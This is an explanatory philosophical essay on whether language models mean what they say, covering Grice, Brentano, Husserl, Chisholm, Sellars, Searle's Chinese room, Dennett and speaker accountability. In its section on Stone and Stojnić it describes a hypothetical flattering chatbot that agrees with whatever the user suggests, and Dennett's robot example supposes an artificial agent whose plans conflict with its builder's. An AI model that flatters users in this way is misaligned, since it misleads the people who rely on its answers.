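# Intentionality, agency and accountability for meaning: can language models mean what they say?

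## What it means to mean something, and what a language model does

Whether language models can mean what they say is a question in the philosophy of language, which studies how words come to be about things and what people do with words. A language model is a computer program that produces text by prediction, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have adapted for conversation. The question arises even in a short exchange, such as when a user types, "What is the capital of Spain?" and the chatbot answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain."

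Most users would call that answer true and think no more about it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and use it to separate what the sentence means from what the chatbot means by it. One can also ask who has to answer for the sentence if it turns out to be wrong. That makes three questions:

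- Does the sentence have content on this occasion, so that it is true or false?
- Does the system mean anything by it?
- Is anyone accountable for it, in that others may properly demand reasons, a correction or compensation from them, or blame them?

Whether a sentence has content, whether anyone meant it, and who is accountable for it are separate questions. Suppose a departures board displays "The next London train leaves at 4 pm." The sentence has content, since a passenger could discover that it is false. Software assembled it from timetable data, so probably nobody meant anything by it at that moment. The railway company is still accountable for it if the train left at 3 pm.

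"Intentionality" is easily confused with the ordinary word "intention". Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at it. The belief that Madrid is in Spain has it, and so do a fear of flying and a map of Castile. An intention is an aim to do something, such as visit Madrid next spring. Every intention has intentionality, because it is about the thing one aims to do, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. Maps and road signs have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use them. A state with original intentionality would not get it from anyone.

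We also need to distinguish three kinds of meaning. Linguistic meaning is what words and sentences mean in their language, whoever uses them. Utterance content is the claim a sentence expresses on one occasion, once context has settled anything ambiguous or left open. Stone and Stojnić give the examples "He noticed a weird racket in the closet," where "racket" may mean a noise or a tennis racket, and "That goes back there," which expresses no definite claim until something fixes the object and the place. Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by producing an utterance, and it can differ from what the words mean. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" means that you should pass it, although the sentence is a question about your abilities. A speaker can also mean something without using words. A woman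 who pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag when someone asks how she is feeling means that she is unwell.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

The most influential account of speaker meaning comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) first set aside natural meaning to focus on the nonnatural meaning that speech has. Natural meaning is the kind involved when a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles, and she cannot then add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning. They mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Nonnatural meaning also allows one to conclude that somebody meant something, or at least should have.

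Grice argued that to mean something in this way, a person must do more than intend to produce a belief in somebody. His example is a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe B was the murderer. The man has not told the detective anything, and we would not say that he meant, by leaving the handkerchief, that B did it. Telling is open, but his plan depends on the detective's failing to see what he intends. Grice therefore added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise her intention.

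Openly intending someone to believe something is not enough for meaning it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that intention, but the head alone would have convinced her. Grice compared two ways of letting Mr. X know about his wife and another man. A photograph of the pair would make Mr. X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. He would learn something from a drawing of the same scene only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice held that one means something by showing the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

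These cases yield three clauses. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for assertions, a speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if there is an audience such that she intends

1. her utterance to produce in that audience the belief that *p*,
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

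An intention with this structure is a communicative intention. For orders and requests, the intended effect is an action instead of a belief. Recognising the intention must give the audience a reason for the response, not just cause it. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt expresses a wish that he should blush. He denied that the grunt means anything, because the recognition causes the blush without giving the man a reason for it.

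On this account, the chatbot means that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it intends the user to believe this, and to believe it because she recognises that intention. The user's trust does not give the chatbot that intention. If she believes the answer because chatbots are usually right about capitals, she may be treating it as a reliable sign, much as a doctor treats spots.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples. A pupil who tells the teacher that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 means what he says, but he is not trying to give the teacher a belief she already has. Reminders raise the same difficulty. Choosing a different intended effect might repair the analysis for these cases. A harder case is a station employee who reads out departures over a loudspeaker without caring whether any passenger believes her. She seems to mean that the train leaves at four without intending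 any effect on anyone. If she does, then a chatbot's lack of any wish to inform the user would not by itself show that it means nothing. But the employee presumably intends to read out those words with their English meaning, and it is disputed whether a chatbot intends even that.

Grice thought speakers form such intentions explicitly only comparatively rarely. He held that we take a speaker to intend what people normally convey by her words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. This reasoning might also let us attribute intentions to machines, since their words fit normal usage and the context too. How strongly that fit supports the attribution depends on how the machine produced the words.

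### How a chatbot produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". A program then picks a token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Sampling usually involves some chance, so the same question can receive differently worded answers. The sentence about Madrid takes at least six such runs. The procedure allows the model to settle on the whole sentence beforehand but doesn't require it.

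The model computes its output with a neural network, which has many layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list using other tokens in the sequence. This is how a model can link "it" to "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy." Researchers call these patterns of numbers activations. When philosophers argue over whether a model has internal states that are about Madrid, they mean these activations.

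The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If we gave it our question about Spain, it might answer, or it might continue with more geography quiz questions.

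Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on selected examples of good replies. They then have people rank alternative replies, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also lists training against a written specification of the model's character as a possible ingredient. These processes shape a persona, the character in whose voice the model writes.

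The persona complicates the question of whether "the chatbot" means anything. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that the software formats a conversation as a transcript between a human and an "Assistant", puts the user's words in the human's turn, and has the model complete the Assistant's. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, since it could hardly continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job without modelling what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from both the network that predicts its lines and the whole system the company deploys. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel.

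That leaves at least three candidates for what means, or fails to mean, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The argument from persona to speaker also has a gap. A character in a novel means her lines within the story, but it doesn't follow that anything outside the story means them. Marks and colleagues, who write for Claude's developer, Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is, and *The Assistant Axis* leaves open how reliably a model stays in character.

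The model usually has more to go on than the user's question. Developers commonly put a system prompt, a text with standing instructions, before the conversation. Some chatbots can also search documents or call other programs, and the results are added to the text that the model continues. Such a chatbot might look up Madrid. Systems that connect a model to tools and databases so that it can carry out tasks are called agents. Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because a special stage of post-training trains them to. Writing out the steps lets them solve problems that need several stages. But Millière and Buckner report evidence that the content and validity of the steps can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct. If the written reasoning included "I should tell the user that it is Madrid", that would be some, though not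 strong, evidence of an intention to inform her.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but it does not follow that this is all they do, or that they cannot mean or intend anything. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, which optimises a model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. We have to study a trained network to find out what it does, and that study might still show that the model lacks intentions.

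### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić bring the philosophy and the engineering together in a puzzle. There are reasons to accept each of the following claims, and they are jointly inconsistent:

1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
2. Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their utterances to be meaningful.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

The way people use chatbots supports the claim that chatbot output is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and he enrolled the children in one. It is hard to describe this without assuming that the names in the output referred to camps and that what it said about them was true. Critics also assume that the output has content when they object that a chatbot has misdescribed a source,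 because they are calling its sentences false, and only a string with content can be false.

The claim that meaning requires communicative intentions goes further than Grice's analysis of speaker meaning, which by itself would allow the sentence about Madrid to be true even if nobody meant it. Grice also hoped to explain what sentences mean in general by what people mean by them. Later philosophers argued that a speaker's intentions on each occasion help determine which words she uses and what they refer to. David Kaplan held that whether someone has uttered "racket" the noise or "racket" the sporting implement depends on which word she intended to repeat. According to Saul Kripke, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from, and Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer count the intention to refer as a communicative intention of Grice's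 kind. Together, these views imply that a chatbot without intentions has only produced a string spelled like the name "Madrid", without using the name.

A chatbot's words do not easily get their meaning from its designers' intentions. Whoever built the departures board decided in advance which sentence should go with which data, but nobody at the company behind a chatbot decided that these particular words should answer this particular question, or what they should refer to.

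Stone and Stojnić base their claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions mainly on what training rewards. A reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour those that convey a particular proposition. They imagine a flattering chatbot and a user who asks whether P or Q is right, adding that he thinks it is P. The chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, so it may simply prefer the word "yes", whatever it conveys. They also draw on theories on which an intention commits an agent to a course of action and rules out alternatives, and they doubt that choosing high-scoring text commits a chatbot in this way. The scores reflect the combined preferences of the people who rated replies, not what this user believes, let alone whether he believes it because he recognises an intention. In their view, system prompts, retrieved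 documents and written reasoning do not remove these difficulties.

This seems the least secure of the three claims. Much of the argument infers what the trained system is like from what training rewarded, and Millière and Buckner warn against this kind of inference. Reward scores help set the weights, but we can't tell from them which internal states lead to a given sentence. Stone and Stojnić are cautious too, at one point writing only that chatbots "may well lack" the desires and intentions in question.

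Any two of the claims rule out the third, so a consistent view must reject at least one. Emily Bender and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), reject the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful. They argue that the meaning readers find in it is an illusion that arises from the readers' own command of language. Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions, and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires such intentions, because they think the history and conventions of words are enough. They can therefore call the sentence about Madrid true while leaving open whether Claude means it.

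*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) shifts the question from the machine's supposed intentions to the conditions under which people deploy it and are accountable for it. It places meaning, interpretation and responsibility on the human side of the exchange. Bender and colleagues had already raised accountability when they observed that readers trace a text to the intent of "some individual or group of individuals who have accountability for what is said". When one person talks to another, the speaker usually has both the intention and the accountability. If Claude gives a user the wrong capital for a country, she can ask who ought to correct the error without first deciding whether Claude intended anything. Answering that won't settle whether the sentence had content, because a company might have to answer for words its customers reasonably relied on, whichever theory of meaning is right.

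## Brentano's thesis and how words come to be about things

Speech is a series of sounds, and it is not obvious how sounds could be about anything. Perhaps they get their aboutness from the thoughts of the people who make them. If so, we need to know how thoughts get theirs, and whether a machine could have it too. The modern discussion of these questions begins with the philosopher Franz Brentano.

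### Brentano's thesis

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano looked for a feature that separates mental phenomena from physical ones. He proposed that every mental phenomenon contains something as its object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, hate or desire, there is something we love, hate or desire. He claimed that no physical phenomenon has an object in this sense. For example, a stone can strike another stone without being about it.

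Brentano called this feature "intentional inexistence", borrowing the idea from medieval philosophers. A girl thinking about a unicorn is thinking about something in particular, even though there are no unicorns, since thinking about a dragon would be a different thought. "Inexistence" could mean that the unicorn exists *in* her thought, or that the mind can be directed at things that do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, scholars still discuss whether Brentano meant one of these or both.

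The first reading wrongly implies that if the girl hopes to meet a unicorn, she hopes to meet something in her own mind. Brentano returned to the problem in a 1911 appendix, where he compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, both exist, and the same goes for a cause and its effect. But when somebody thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He suggested that thinking of an object may only resemble a relation, and that we might call it "quasi-relational". Some later philosophers have accepted that there are things that don't exist and that these can be the objects of such thoughts, but most analytic philosophers have rejected this view.

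Brentano's passage makes two separate claims. The first is that minds are directed at things, which is hard to deny. The second is that *only* minds are. A printed sentence about unicorns seems to refute the second claim, because it is a physical object and it is about unicorns. Brentano's defenders can answer that the sentence has only derived intentionality, and that only minds have the original kind. This answer would imply that any machine with original intentionality has a mind, but it leaves open whether any machine has it. Brentano's thesis therefore cannot show by itself that chatbots' words have only derived meaning.

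### Speech as a way of acting on other minds

Anton Marty (1847–1914), a Swiss follower of Brentano who taught in Prague, applied these ideas to language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anton Marty* (2008), he studied language as the "purposeful manifestation of inner life" through signs, most of which work only because of custom and tradition. He argued that language was purposeful from the start, because people needed to communicate and cooperate, although nobody planned it. He was responding to some of his contemporaries, who thought language had developed from reflexive sounds.

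On Marty's account, someone who makes a statement has two intentions. If she says "It is raining," her primary intention is to bring the hearer to judge, as she does, that it is raining. Her secondary intention is to achieve this by showing that she judges so herself. When she expresses feeling or will, she similarly shows her own attitude in order to produce a like attitude in the hearer. Marty called this communicative function the meaning of a statement in a wide sense. In a narrower sense, its meaning is the content of the judgement, here that it is raining.

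This comes close to Grice's analysis, which appeared half a century later. But for Grice, the hearer is supposed to form a belief because he recognises that the speaker intends him to, whereas for Marty he is supposed to form it because he trusts the judgement she displays. A speaker who has no judgement to display can therefore at best pretend to do what Marty describes, as a liar does.

Edmund Husserl, another of Brentano's students, founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. In *Logical Investigations*, first published in 1900 and 1901, Husserl (2001) distinguishes expressions from mere indications. An involuntary frown may indicate that a man is annoyed, but he communicates nothing by it. Sounds or written marks become speech when a speaker produces them to express himself about something. To do this, he must give them a sense through mental acts that Husserl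 calls sense-giving acts.

Husserl also held that a hearer understands a speaker only if he takes him to be a person who is "not merely uttering sounds but speaking to him". On Husserl's account, we hear someone recounting, doubting or wishing much as we see that somebody is angry, without having to reason our way to it. But the hearer perceives the speaker's mental acts only from outside, without living through them, and can be wrong about whether they are there. That would explain how a user could have a vivid impression that a chatbot is speaking to her, and why the impression is weak evidence that anyone is speaking.

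Unlike Marty, Husserl did not think that meaning depends on communication. We also use words in silent thought, and they mean the same there as in conversation. Someone who tells herself "You have gone wrong" isn't informing herself that she has made this judgement, since she is aware of making it. Her words have meaning because a mental act directs them at something. Husserl denied that a mental association could direct words in this way. Even if the idea of A regularly calls up the idea of B, that does not make A express the idea of B. When we use a word with understanding, we are interested in the thing we are talking about rather than the word's sound or shape, and we don't need to see or picture that thing.

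Husserl also separated what a speaker asserts from her act of judging. If a geometry teacher says that the three perpendiculars of a triangle intersect at a point, she reveals that she judges this to be true, but her assertion is about triangles, not about her. Its content is the same whoever asserts it, and does not cease to exist when she stops thinking about geometry. The content also differs from the object, since "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both name Napoleon but differ in meaning.

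If a chatbot prints the teacher's sentence, the words could have the same content as hers even if they express no judgement. Husserl would still require somebody to give them that sense. Perhaps the reader can, because Husserl held that words awaken sense-giving acts in those who understand them. This would make the sentence meaningful to the reader without making the chatbot a speaker.

### Chisholm's criterion and his dispute with Sellars

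The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned Brentano's claim about minds into a claim about sentences. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), he gave the name "Brentano's thesis" to the view that intentionality is unique to the mental. He then argued that we need sentences with certain logical features to describe minds, but not to describe physical things.

The first feature is the failure of existential inference. If Diogenes kicked an honest man, then an honest man existed, but if he only looked for one, it doesn't follow that one existed or that none did. Chisholm's later chapter *Intentional Inexistence* uses this example to explain how an attitude can have an object although the object does not exist. We only need to say what follows from the sentence, so we no longer have to ask where the missing object is.

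The second feature is the failure of substitution, in which replacing one name with another for the same thing can turn a true report of a belief into a false one. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so if Hesperus is shining, Phosphorus is shining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman called Ava, who sees the planet and believes that Hesperus is shining, but thinks that "Phosphorus" names a different planet. The report "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is then true, but "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false.

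Neither feature exactly separates sentences about minds from other sentences. It is a necessary truth that eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but it is not a necessary truth that the number of planets is greater than seven. Substitution fails here even though the sentences are not about anyone's mind. "Ava sees a planet" is about her mind, but on its usual reading it implies that there is a planet. The dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* spends two chapters on Chisholm's many attempts to find an adequate criterion.

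Even a perfect criterion would only sort descriptions into kinds, and we would still have to find out whether a given description is true. The sentence "Claude believes that Hesperus is shining" has the logical features of a report about a mind whether or not Claude has one.

Reports about language have these features too. If a newspaper claims that a unicorn has escaped from a zoo, it doesn't follow that there is a unicorn. So thought and language seem to share intentionality. Chisholm and another American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, debated which explains the other in letters they published in 1958. As Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality*, neither thought that talk of behaviour alone could replace talk of thinking and believing. They disagreed over whether an account of what words mean has to mention thoughts.

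Chisholm argued that thoughts are the source of all intentionality. He held that our thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, although they would be much cruder, but that language would not be about anything without thoughts. If there were no people and the mark "Hund" somehow turned up from time to time, it would not mean *dog*. Chisholm (1984) still defended this position in *The Primacy of the Intentional*. On this view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because German speakers use it to express their thoughts about horses.

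Sellars held that someone who says "'Pferd' means *horse*" is telling an English speaker that "Pferd" plays the same role in German that "horse" plays in English, not describing a relation between a word and anybody's thoughts. The role includes what people say when they see a horse, what they infer from such remarks, and what they do as a result.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars told a story to show how people could have the idea of meaning before the idea of a thought. He imagined ancestors who talk about public objects and about what words mean, but have no notion of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. He proposes a theory that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, cause both their intelligent behaviour and their talk. His neighbours learn the theory and eventually report their own thoughts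 without first observing their own behaviour. They understand how thoughts are about things by comparing them with meaningful speech.

Sellars could agree with the objection that Jones's neighbours must have been thinking all along. He held that thoughts lead us to speak, but that we understand speech before we understand thoughts. Similarly, doctors may first identify a virus through the symptoms it causes.

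The two philosophers disagreed about what aboutness consists in. Chisholm's example of the mark in an empty world doesn't decide between them, because the mark also has no role in a language, so both views imply that it means nothing. A better test would be a system that uses "Hund" in many of the right connections but may or may not think about dogs. Chatbots may be such systems, but neither philosopher had one to consider.

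### Searle on how speakers lend meaning to sounds

The American philosopher John Searle sided with Chisholm and tried to explain how words get their intentionality from minds. In *Intentionality* (1983), he began with how mental states can succeed or fail. A belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining, and an intention to open an umbrella succeeds only if one opens it. Searle called such requirements a mental state's conditions of satisfaction.

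When a speaker says "It is raining" and means it, she has two intentions. She intends to produce those sounds, and this intention succeeds once she has produced them. She also intends the sounds to have a condition of satisfaction of their own, namely that it is raining. A student who repeats "Es regnet" to practise her German has only the first intention, so the weather makes no difference to whether she succeeds. If she uses the same words to tell someone about the weather, what she says is false if it is not raining. In Searle's terms, the speaker imposes conditions of satisfaction on the sounds. She can do this because her mental states already have such conditions.

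Searle also separated meaning something from trying to communicate it. This helps explain how the station employee can mean her departure announcements even if she doesn't care whether anyone believes them. She can intend her words to be true only if the train leaves at four, and so mean that it does, without intending to make anyone believe it.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle illustrated three ways of talking about intentionality. "I am thirsty" describes a state with original intentionality, which he called intrinsic. "The French sentence '*J'ai soif*' means that I am thirsty" describes derived intentionality. French speakers gave the sentence its meaning, and it keeps that meaning when nobody is using it. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, since the lawn doesn't want anything. Someone who applies this scheme to chatbots can accept that "Madrid is the capital of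 Spain" has derived intentionality, even on a screen, and still treat "Claude thinks that Madrid is the capital" as a figure of speech. But they would need to argue that a computer, like a lawn, has no original intentionality.

### The Chinese room

Searle had given his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His target was the claim that a computer with the right program would literally understand language. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. One such story might tell of a customer who receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't mention it. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand:

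1. A man who knows English but no Chinese is alone in a locked room.
2. People outside send in sheets of Chinese writing, together with English instructions for matching characters by their shapes.
3. He follows the instructions, copies out certain characters and returns them. The people outside regard some of the sheets as stories and others as questions, and they regard what he returns as answers. He knows nothing of this.
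4. The instructions are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
5. He still understands no Chinese. If he receives questions in English, he answers them equally well, but he does so because he understands them.

The man has carried out the program without coming to understand Chinese, so carrying out a program cannot be enough for understanding. A computer running the same program has no further basis for understanding, since it too handles symbols according to their form. Searle later argued more briefly that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content.

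Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine that thinks, and he allowed that something else with the same causal powers might think too. He denied only that running a program is enough to make a machine think.

Language models work differently from Schank's programs, since nobody writes the rules by which they answer. But a person with a model's weights and enough time could in principle do its arithmetic by hand, and so produce its side of a conversation in Chinese without learning what any of it was about. If Searle's argument succeeds against Schank's programs, it also succeeds against the claim that a language model understands merely because of the computation it performs.

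The best-known response is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man does not understand Chinese but argue that he is only one part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the instructions, the sheets and his notes. Similarly, we don't expect any single one of an English speaker's nerve cells to understand English.

Searle answered that the man could memorise all the instructions and do the work in his head, even outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also found it implausible that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce something that does.

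This answer is not conclusive. The instructions could in principle support a second set of beliefs and memories in the same body, separate from what the man can report. His failure to understand Chinese would then not show that this second system fails to understand it. Searle answered that the part of the man that deals with English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that deals with Chinese knows only which shapes follow which. Defenders of the systems reply deny that this is all the second system knows, and the example does not prove them wrong.

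I think the Chinese room shows only that someone inside a system can produce perfect answers in a language without understanding it. Good answers therefore don't prove that whatever carries out the steps understands the language, but the thought experiment leaves open whether something else in the system does.

### Dennett's denial of original intentionality

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that human thoughts have original intentionality, as Searle and Chisholm had assumed they do. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he began with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, and releases a drink. A metal disc of the right size and weight can also put it into Q, and we would say that the machine has mistaken the disc for a quarter.

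Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where it reacts the same way to a local coin, the quarter-balboa. If its new owners install it because it detects those coins, Q comes to represent quarter-balboas. Q would now be a mistaken response to an American quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Most philosophers would agree that Q's meaning is derived, because it depends on what people use the machine for.

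Dennett then asked readers to imagine that they want to survive, frozen, into the twenty-fifth century. They might build a robot to carry and protect the capsule that holds them. Since nobody can foresee the next several centuries, the robot must find energy, avoid dangers, make plans and perhaps bargain with other robots. Its plans could become complicated and might conflict with what its builder wanted. Dennett argued that, on Searle's view, the robot's states would still have only derived intentionality, because it exists to serve its builder's purposes.

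But human beings are in much the same position. On the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot was designed to serve something else's survival, then ours is derived too. Dennett accepted this conclusion. He thought that our thoughts are no less meaningful as a result, but that an artefact could have the same kind of meaning.

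A natural reply is that our intentionality evolved but isn't derived from natural selection's, because natural selection has none. A road sign gets its meaning from people who have thoughts about roads, but natural selection has no thoughts or purposes, and to say that it designed the eye for seeing is only a useful figure of speech. Evolution produced eyes without being able to see, and it may have produced minds that are about things without being about anything itself. Some philosophers go further and argue that natural selection gives our mental states their original content by giving them functions.

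Dennett knew that natural selection has no mind, and he thought this supported his view. In his view, meaning emerged gradually from processes that had none, and there was no first creature whose states suddenly had original intentionality. This is plausible as history, but it doesn't show that our intentionality is derived the way a road sign's is, because the distinction between original and derived intentionality can be real even if it has no sharp boundary.

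The reply seems right to me, but it makes it harder to deny that machines can mean anything. If natural selection can shape a creature whose states are about things in their own right, then being shaped by something else does not show that a system's intentionality is borrowed. The builders of a chatbot, unlike natural selection, have minds and purposes, but so do teachers, and the beliefs about Madrid that a teacher deliberately gives a pupil are still the pupil's own. If a chatbot lacks original intentionality, it is not simply because people trained it.

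### What a machine speaker would need

Under all of these accounts, the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be true when a chatbot prints it, but the accounts differ on what the chatbot would need in order to mean it.

For Marty, a chatbot that prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would mean it only if it judged that Madrid is the capital and printed the sentence to bring the user to the same judgement by showing her its own. Husserl would not require this purpose, since he allowed for meaning in silent thought, but he would require an act directed at the city and not just at the word "Madrid". He described such acts as experiences, so a chatbot without experience could not perform them.

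Chisholm's view requires the chatbot to have thoughts about Madrid and to use the sentence to express them. On Sellars's view, we should look at how the chatbot uses the word. It can infer from the sentence that Madrid is in Spain, and it can withdraw the sentence if the user shows that it conflicts with something else. It is less clear that it can do anything equivalent to recognising Madrid on arrival, or to acting on what it says by taking a train to the city. Cameras and tools might provide some of these connections between its words and the world.

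Searle would say that a camera only adds more symbols for the program to process. He considered a robot with a television camera and mechanical limbs, and argued that the man in the Chinese room could process the camera's signals and send signals to the limbs without knowing he was doing either. He thought a machine speaker would need mental states of its own and hardware with the causal powers to produce them. He did not specify those powers, which makes it hard to test a computer for them.

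Dennett's requirement is the easiest to test. The chatbot would have to behave in ways we can best explain and predict by assuming it has beliefs about Madrid and aims in talking about it. One good answer would be poor evidence of this, but the evidence would be better if the chatbot used the same information to plan a trip, correct a map and notice that a user had confused Madrid with Barcelona. It could pass some of these tests and fail others, and Dennett would not expect there always to be a further fact about whether it *really* meant what it said.

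## Why holding people to their words presumes that they are agents

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and tells the town council, "The bridge is safe." The council opens it to traffic, and a week later it collapses. If a faulty gauge had misled the council, they would replace the gauge, and nobody would expect it to explain itself. The people who relied on the engineer can demand more from her, and each demand assumes something about her:

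- They can ask for her reasons. This assumes that she had grounds for what she said, or should have had, and that she can explain them.
- They can ask her to retract it. This assumes that the claim is hers. Anyone can deny that the bridge was safe, but only she can take back her assurance.
- They can ask for an apology. This assumes that she did something wrong, such as lying or skipping part of the inspection, and that she can recognise that it was wrong.
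- They can ask for compensation. This assumes that they lost something by relying on her words and that the loss should fall on her. It assumes much less about her mind. If she dies, her estate may still have to pay, although it cannot apologise for her.

These demands would make no sense if she had only mumbled the words in her sleep. When we make them, we rely on a presumption of agency, the default assumption that words come from someone who produced them on purpose and can answer for them. We give up this assumption when we learn that it is false.

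### The communicative presumption

Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic communication and speech acts* (1979), call an important part of this default the communicative presumption. This is the belief, shared by a linguistic community, that whenever one member says something to another, the speaker has a recognisable purpose, such as asserting, promising, warning or apologising. Philosophers call these illocutionary acts, meaning things we do *in* saying something. The belief has to be mutual, or the engineer could not count on the councillors to look for a purpose in her words. She expects them to look for one, and they know that she expects this.

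The councillors presume only that she has some purpose. To work out what it is, they rely on her words and on assumptions they share with her. Bach and Harnish point out that "I'm going to pay you back for that" could be a promise or a threat. Similarly, "The bridge is safe" could be an official finding, if the council has just asked for one, or reassurance for a nervous passenger. The council, unlike the passenger, could reasonably ask to see her calculations.

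On this theory, a speaker has communicated as soon as her hearers recognise which attitude she is expressing. If the councillors see that the engineer is expressing a belief that the bridge is safe, she has succeeded, even if none of them believes her. Convincing them is a further effect, which she may or may not want. This makes it easier to explain how a pupil can tell his teacher the date of the Battle of Waterloo, since he can express a belief without trying to convince her of it. The engineer is also answerable to councillors who did not believe her. They have lost nothing by relying on her, but they can still ask her to defend or withdraw the claim.

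### What defeats the presumption

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep. He has used the right words but has not promised anything. If the engineer murmurs "The bridge is safe" in her sleep, her husband might infer that work is worrying her, but he can't ask her to defend what she said, because she wasn't claiming anything.

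The same is true if her parrot has picked up the sentence. If a council opened a bridge because of what a parrot said, only the council would be to blame. If the engineer left the parrot in the council chamber to mislead people, she would be accountable for that, but, like Grice's man with the handkerchief, she would have planted evidence without telling anyone anything.

Recitation is different because the person reciting is awake and speaks on purpose. Bach and Harnish note that a hearer who thinks someone is merely reciting a speech or practising her English has no reason to look for the usual kind of purpose in her words. If the engineer reads a colleague's report aloud, she is accountable for reading it accurately, but not for its findings. An actor who plays an engineer and declares the bridge safe is accountable to the director if she changes the line, but not to a spectator who later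 drives across a real bridge. The actor also cannot always restore the presumption by wanting to. If she notices a real fire and shouts a warning from the stage, the audience may think it is part of the play.

When a speaker makes a slip of the tongue, the communicative presumption holds but leads the hearers to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the engineer means to say "The bridge is unsafe" but says "The bridge is safe." She did not mean that the bridge is safe, and it would be wrong to call her a liar. She still has to correct the mistake once she notices it, and the council can complain that an engineer should be careful with that word.

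Coercion only partly stops a person's words from being her own. Suppose the builder threatens to hurt the engineer's children unless she tells the council that the bridge is safe. If she complies, she speaks on purpose and intends the councillors to believe her because they recognise that intention. She therefore means what she says on Grice's analysis, although she doesn't believe it. The threat gives her an excuse, perhaps a complete one, but she should still warn the council as soon as she safely can. If the builder were standing next to her with a gun, the councillors could no longer take her to be expressing her own belief and should not rely on what she said.

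So no one is accountable for words spoken in sleep or squawked by a parrot. In the other cases, someone is still accountable, but for something else, such as an accurate reading, a prompt correction or a warning.

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a similar distinction for actions in general. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he discussed "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of spite, but you will not resent it in the same way. Excuses like "She didn't realise" and "They forced her" show that a person meant no harm on this occasion, and we go on expecting consideration from her. Other pleas, such as that someone is a very young child or has severe delusions, lead us to see him, at least for the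 time being, as someone to look after, treat or train. Strawson called this the objective attitude.

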